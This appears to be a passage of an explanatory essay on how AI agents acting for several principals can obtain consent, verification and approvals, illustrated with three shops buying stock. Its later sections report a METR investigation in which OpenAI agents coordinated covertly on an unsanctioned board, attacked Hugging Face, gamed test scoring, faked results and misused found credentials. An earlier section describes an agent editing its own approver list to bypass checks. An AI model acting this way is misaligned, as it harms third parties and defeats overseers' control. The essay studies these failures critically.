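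Those numbers describe what researchers have chosen to study, not how often assistants fail, and 30 of the 58 papers were preprints. Still, Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method that reliably turns several people's wishes into a workable and fair final plan. One tested safeguard is to tell an agent to put its principal's instructions and private limits first when someone else applies pressure. This has to balance protecting the principal against the risk of refusing legitimate requests. It also assumes that the agent has only one principal, so it can't determine how to divide 40 crates between Birch and Cedar.

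The owners of the two shops, Birch and Cedar, can decide how to divide a shortage more easily than their agent can. If they agree beforehand to split any shortage equally, the agent can give each shop 20 crates without favoring either. If they haven't agreed on a rule, the agent should tell both owners about the shortage and ask what to do, because its authority to spend Birch's money doesn't include authority to decide how much Birch should give up for Cedar.

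### Many copies of one model

Finally, suppose each of the three shops has its own agent with full authority to buy, and all three agents run on the same model. They read the supplier's contract and agree to it within four seconds. One could describe this as a single piece of software agreeing with itself, which would make counting three acceptances seem odd.

When three shops use agents that run on the same model, the agents still count as three for the question of authority, because each acts under a separate grant from a separate owner. The shops would be no less committed if all three had relied on the same lawyer. Likewise, sharing a model gives no agent authority over another agent's principal.

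The copies' agreement is much weaker as evidence that the contract is good. Suppose each of the three agents has a 5 percent chance of missing an automatic renewal clause. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it once in 8,000 contracts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they always made the same mistakes, all three would miss it once in 20. The rate for real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their owners give them different instructions and information. An owner who is reassured by the other agents' approval should know whether they run on the same model as hers.

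If the agents are copies, Ash's agent might also reason that it would accept the plan in Birch's place, so Birch's agent would too, and report Birch's agreement without asking for it. The prediction could easily be wrong, because Ash's agent hasn't seen Birch's instructions. In the original example, those instructions allowed Birch's agent only to collect prices. Even a correct prediction would establish only what Birch's agent was going to say, and Birch's owner could still change her mind before then.

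## Whether an agent acting for one party can set up consent or verification for all

Ash's agent could build an approval page where each shop answers for itself, so the agent doesn't have to guess what Birch and Cedar would say. The supplier could then check the answers before shipping anything. All three shops might benefit, but the agent works only for Ash, and Birch and Cedar may reasonably ask what gives it the right to run their approvals.

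### Five acts involved in setting up a mechanism

Setting up the page involves at least five acts, and they need different kinds of authority:

| Act | What Ash's agent does | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Suggests the page and its rules | None over the other shops, though Ash must allow it to make the suggestion |
| Enrolling its own principal | Accepts the rules for Ash | Ash's authority to accept those rules |
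| Admitting others | Lets Cedar join | The existing members' permission to admit newcomers, plus Cedar's own acceptance |
| Certifying | Declares that Birch and Cedar have consented, so that the supplier can treat the declaration as their consent | Authority from Birch and from Cedar, or from an institution that already has power over them |
| Changing the rules | Replaces "all three must approve" with "any two may approve" | The agreement of everyone the rules bind, or a procedure for changes that they have already accepted |

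Birch can ignore a proposal and owe nothing. The agent still needs Ash's permission to make one, because the proposal may reveal how much stock Ash needs. The agent also gains some influence by writing the first draft, since it picks the deadline, the wording of the question and what happens when a shop doesn't answer. If the page opens with "yes" already ticked, a busy owner may leave it that way.

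Ash's agent can order up to $10,000 of stock, but this doesn't clearly allow it to enrol Ash in a scheme where the other shops could vote to make Ash buy something every month. Ibrahim and Li require agents to function only under a user's delegation, which here would have to cover the scheme's rules as well as the first purchase.

Admitting Cedar affects the shops that have already joined. If the rules divide any unpaid share among the other members and Cedar is close to bankruptcy, letting it in could cost Birch half of Cedar's $8,000, so Birch has good reason to want a say. Adding Cedar's name to the member list without its consent also doesn't make it a member, just as writing "all three shops agree" didn't make it a buyer.

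Ash's agent needs no authority from Birch to pass on a message that Birch has signed, because the supplier can check the signature itself. But if the agent issues its own certificate in place of Birch's message, that certificate is only a relayed approval, however official it looks, unless Birch has agreed to let the agent speak for it in this way. The supplier could agree with Ash to accept such certificates, and Ash might then have to compensate the supplier for a false one, but their agreement wouldn't make Birch owe anything.

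The agent that runs the page probably has the password to change its rules. If the agent replaced "all three" with "any two", Cedar would be exposed to orders it had voted against. The members could sensibly let the agent fix spelling mistakes or move the page to another server without asking. They should keep control of the list of members, the number of approvals and the spending limits.

### Two-phase commit

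Database engineers developed two-phase commit in the 1970s to make several computers either all complete a transaction or all abandon it. One program, the coordinator, collects the votes, but it may finalise the transaction only after every party has voted yes. Ash's agent could coordinate the joint order like this:

1. It sends the same terms to all three shops, each of which would buy a third of the stock for $8,000.
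2. A shop that wants to join sets aside $8,000, saves a record of its promise and votes yes. Any shop can vote no.
3. If all three vote yes, the coordinator saves the decision "commit" and then tells the shops and the supplier. If a shop votes no or misses the deadline, the coordinator saves "abort" and the shops release their money.

If Ash and Birch vote yes and Cedar doesn't answer, nobody buys anything. Ash's agent can organise the whole procedure without having the power to vote on Cedar's behalf.

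A coordinator that fails midway causes more trouble. If it crashes before Birch has voted, Birch can withdraw. But if it stops responding after all three shops have voted yes, Birch can't tell whether it saved "commit" before crashing. If Birch releases its $8,000 and the coordinator had already told the supplier to go ahead, the supplier would be missing a third of its payment. If Birch keeps the money aside, it can't spend it on anything else, possibly for days.

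Birch can ask the other parties and follow the decision if Cedar or the supplier has already received it. If nobody has, all three shops have to wait. When the coordinator restarts, it reads its saved record, finishes announcing a "commit" if it finds one, and otherwise aborts. If its records are permanently lost, the owners have to resolve the matter themselves.

An expiry time creates a different risk. Suppose Birch's vote expires at 5 p.m., the coordinator saves "commit" at 4:59, and the message reaches Birch at 5:01. Birch has already released its money, while Ash and Cedar think the order is final. A better solution is to keep copies of the coordinator's record on several machines, including some that Ash doesn't control, so that another program can take over.

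A yes vote takes away Birch's freedom to change its mind, so Birch's agent needs authority to cast one. A similar commitment in US sales law is the firm offer, a merchant's signed promise to keep an offer open, which can bind the merchant for up to three months even if nobody paid for the promise. Two-phase commit does not check this authority. If Birch's agent is authorized only to collect prices but votes yes, the coordinator will still count the vote.

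The standard procedure can recover from a crashed coordinator but doesn't protect against a dishonest one. Ash's agent could receive two votes and announce three. The shops can largely prevent this by signing their votes along with the exact terms, and having the supplier check all three signatures before it ships. The coordinator then only has to deliver the votes, and nobody has to trust its report of them.

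### Three approvals out of five

One unreachable owner can hold up a two-phase commit. Threshold approval instead lets an action go ahead once a set number of named parties have approved it. Among the three shops, a rule that "any two may approve" would bind the third only if it had accepted that rule beforehand. A business can adopt a threshold for its own decisions much more easily. For example, Birch's owner could appoint five AI approvers and allow a purchase when at least three approve.

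Each approver wrongly accepts a bad order 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that three or more err together is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

There are ten ways to pick three approvers who err, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five. About 0.12 percent of bad orders, or one in 860, get through.

Copies of one model may share the same fault, like the three shops' agents that all read the supplier's contract. If all five approvers miss the same bad orders, 5 percent get through, which is no better than having a single approver. If they behave like one approver on a fifth of the bad orders and independently on the rest, the failure rate is

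0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%,

which is still about nine times the rate for independent approvers.

Birch's owner could require all five to approve. If their errors were independent, about three in ten million bad orders would get through. But if each approver also wrongly rejects 5 percent of good orders, the rule would block about 23 percent of them. And if all five share the same fault, the rule would still let through 5 percent of bad orders.

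Varying the approvers helps more. If three of the five are copies that always err together, they can meet the threshold by themselves, so 5 percent of bad orders still get through however good the other two are. If only two are copies and the other three are independent, the rate falls to about 0.7 percent. A sensible rule is therefore to give no single model enough votes to approve an order alone. But even five different models could make the same mistake if they all rely on the same forged invoice.

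### Who can get around the approvals

A three-of-five rule also fails if somebody can complete the purchase without three independent approvals. For example, if Birch's purchasing agent can edit the list of approvers, it could replace three of them with programs that approve every purchase. It could then meet the three-approval requirement by itself.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to measure this. For each outcome, such as making a payment, they look for the groups of people and programs that could bring it about together. A group is minimal if it could no longer do so after losing any one member. The number who really have to take part is the size of the smallest such group:

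m(x) = the smallest |S|, over every group S that can bring about outcome x.

If the approval system works as intended and the purchasing agent has to submit each order, m is four, counting the agent and three approvers. If the agent can rewrite the list of approvers, m is one.

The researchers applied this measure to 13 configurations of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored login details. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the assistant could bring about 597 of these outcomes but needed the user for 279 of them. In Full Access mode, it could bring about all 599 alone, so the choice of mode mainly affected how much the assistant could do without anyone else.

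Adding a reviewer can provide a check. In Gemini CLI's default mode, switching on an AI reviewer raised the average number of participants needed to bring about an outcome from 1.86 to 2.84. But a mode's name can be misleading. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but a single participant could bring about the same 537 outcomes in that mode as in the ordinary one. In the Codex mode where an AI reviewer replaces the user, the reviewer could bring about 134 outcomes by itself.

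Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks either. The assistants that Codex creates to help with a task inherit the main assistant's permissions, so each can act alone. Chen, Jing and colleagues call this authority replication, as opposed to authority separation, where the new agent's participation becomes necessary. If Birch hires four more agents and each can place orders, it has five buyers but no check unless one of them must approve what another wants to buy.

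The measure counts each reviewer as a separate participant, no matter how careless it is or how similar to the others. Five identical approvers would get the full score, even though they would share the same errors. The researchers might also have missed some ways of bringing about an outcome, in which case fewer participants would be needed than they report. Their results apply to particular versions of three coding tools, so they don't show how well approval rules work in purchasing systems.

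### Cooperation through a voluntary mediator

An agent can sometimes change what other parties do without having any power over them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in a 2009 paper on mediators. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that acts for the players who choose to delegate to it and can base its actions on which players have delegated.

Suppose two shops, Ash and Birch, can each help pay for holiday lights on their street. If both pay, each gains $300 overall. If only one pays, it gains nothing and the other gains $500. If neither pays, each gains $100. In this prisoner's dilemma, each shop gains more by not paying, whatever the other does, so two selfish shops end up with $100 each when they could have had $300.

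Now suppose Ash's agent proposes a mediator with a simple public rule. If both shops delegate, it pays for both. If only one delegates, it doesn't pay for that shop. Ash's gains, in hundreds of dollars, are:

| Ash's choice | Birch pays | Birch doesn't pay | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't pay | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for Ash than refusing to pay, and it is $200 better if Birch delegates too. The same is true for Birch. If both delegate, neither gains by leaving, because a shop that leaves gets $100 instead of $300.

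The mediator has no authority over a shop that stays out and never makes a choice for it. It does influence the shop by making staying out less attractive, since a shop that refuses to pay can no longer take advantage of one that has delegated. Birch's agent would still need Birch's permission to delegate, because delegating lets the mediator spend Birch's money.

The mediator doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that universal defection remains an equilibrium under such mechanisms. If Birch is determined not to pay, Ash gains $100 whether it delegates or not, so it has no reason to delegate. Both shops also have to trust the mediator to follow its published rule, which is harder if the mediator runs on Ash's computer.

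The rule that helps the shops cooperate could also help them keep prices high, which would harm their customers, who never delegated anything. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms like these could support collusion. Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in many countries, even if every shop consents freely.

### Contracts among agents

A contract can solve the same problem without a mediator. Suppose the shops agree that if only one pays for the lights, the other must give it $300. A shop that pays then always gains $300. A shop that doesn't pay gains $200 if the other pays and $100 otherwise. Each shop is now better off paying, whatever the other does, as long as somebody enforces the contract.

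*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, applied this idea to reinforcement learning (RL), in which software agents learn from rewards by trial and error. The agents could voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on what happened. Tewolde and colleagues report that some contracts of this kind can rule out outcomes that are worse for the group, but may divide the gains unequally.

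Acceptance also matters for practical reasons. Economists have shown that letting players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to side payments without anyone else's agreement does not lead them to cooperate. Later researchers therefore focused on gradual payments or on contracts that take effect only after the players accept them.

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could propose and use such mechanisms. The agents played four games in which selfish choices make everyone worse off, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about paying for something all the players share. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

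For mediators and contracts, every agent in a game first wrote a proposal. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. Finally, each agent decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract, and played the game. The researchers also tested repeated games with the same partner and two systems that showed agents a new partner's past behaviour. In the results, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates:

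| Mechanism | Average score | Score after more successful models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Record of partners' behaviour, including whom their past partners had dealt with | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Record of partners' own past games only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

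The last column shows results for a simulated population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others. Mediators did worse than contracts at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, but the two mechanisms did about equally well in the simulated population.

In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal got every player's vote 70 to 90 percent of the time. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone cooperating. This is good evidence that an agent acting for itself, with no authority over the others, can help a group by proposing a mechanism.

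Contracts that the agents accepted could still produce unfair results. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, above the 1 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated and shared the gains normally. Cooperation already gives the group its highest total in these games, so Gemini gained partly at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged 0.56. Birch's owner might therefore want to read a contract that her agent has accepted, even if every other agent accepted it too.

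The experiment simplified the question of authority because every agent fully controlled its own moves, and the game's software counted the votes and enforced the result. No agent had to prove that an absent player had agreed, and none could change the rules during the game. The models were also playing for points, and developers have since released more capable ones.

### A checker built by one of the parties

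The three shops have no such neutral software. If Ash's agent builds the approval page, it might also write the program that checks the approvals and shows the supplier a green light. That program could easily have an innocent fault, such as counting Ash's vote twice. Ash also wants the discount, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient checker.

Who wrote the program matters much less if the supplier can repeat the check. To do that, the supplier needs the original signed approvals, the exact terms the shops signed, and a list of the shops that have to sign. It also needs the public keys that match Birch's and Cedar's signatures, which it has to get from Birch and Cedar or from another source it already trusts.

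The source of the keys matters especially because anyone can create a key and attach a shop's name to it, as with decentralised identifiers. If Ash's agent signed the order with a key it had made up for Cedar, the checker would show a green light, and so would any untampered copy of the checker that used the same keys.

Publishing the program's code helps, but Ash could publish one version and run another. The supplier avoids this problem by running the check on its own computer. A successful check still shows only that somebody signed these terms with Birch's key. Like the hashes in the Legal Context Protocol, it doesn't prove that the signer had authority to accept the terms.

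Other people can't repeat every check. If Ash's agent reports that Cedar's owner said yes by phone, the supplier can't rerun that call, but it can call her itself, or the shops can appoint somebody who gains nothing from the order to do so. For large numbers of small approvals, the supplier could call a random tenth of the shops. If 20 of the approvals were false, it would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. But it would miss a single false approval nine times out of ten, so for a $24,000 order it should call every shop.

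### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created rules for one another on a much larger scale, without the company's permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

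OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, which they were supposed to work on separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

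No person had put any of these agents in charge, yet some gave orders. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments from this agent, directly or through others. It was well placed to organise the work because it had taken over research notes from an earlier agent with the same task and had a large budget left, but neither gave it authority over the other agents.

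Some agents treated the group as an authority anyway. One agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its chances at its own task, and wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In another case, an agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted the permanent loss of its target. The agent was considerate to ask first, but the volunteer had no right to give up work that OpenAI had assigned to it.

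Most agents seem to have joined the attack mainly because they thought it would help with their own tasks, rather than out of obedience. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might also have contributed.

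The agents developed their own words for coordinating, such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner". These sometimes worked well. When the agent in charge of a shared file went silent, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file from a backup. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Few agents could even have read the message in that time.

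Asking for consent prevented some harm. An agent with access to somebody else's email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. But a different agent found login details for an outside service and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had forbidden their use. The board's members could restrain one another, but they couldn't give permission on behalf of the companies whose systems they were using. At least one agent recognised this, writing that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

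On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, an agent introduced digital signatures. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nobody outside the board had confirmed who held which key or what the holder was allowed to decide. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

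These signatures spread because other agents chose to copy them, and personal mailboxes spread the same way. The first mailbox that METR found never received a message. About five hours later, another agent apparently reinvented the idea, and this time other agents adopted it. Both inventors could suggest a mailbox without any authority, but they couldn't make the others use one.

METR's investigation depended partly on what it was investigating. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts contained results the agents had faked, although the examples METR noticed were small tests. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

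There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed a transcript, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent that produced it. In one case, an analysis agent suggested that a malicious and deceptive change to Hugging Face's software was less concerning because the board had approved it, although the board had no authority to do so.

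METR reduced its dependence on OpenAI in ways that other investigators could copy. After starting with about 285 selected transcripts, it asked for a broader set of records. It then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The results indicated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. METR could also state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important. If Ash's agent ran the approval page, Birch could similarly ask for the right to see all the original approvals, choose which ones to check and tell the supplier what it found.
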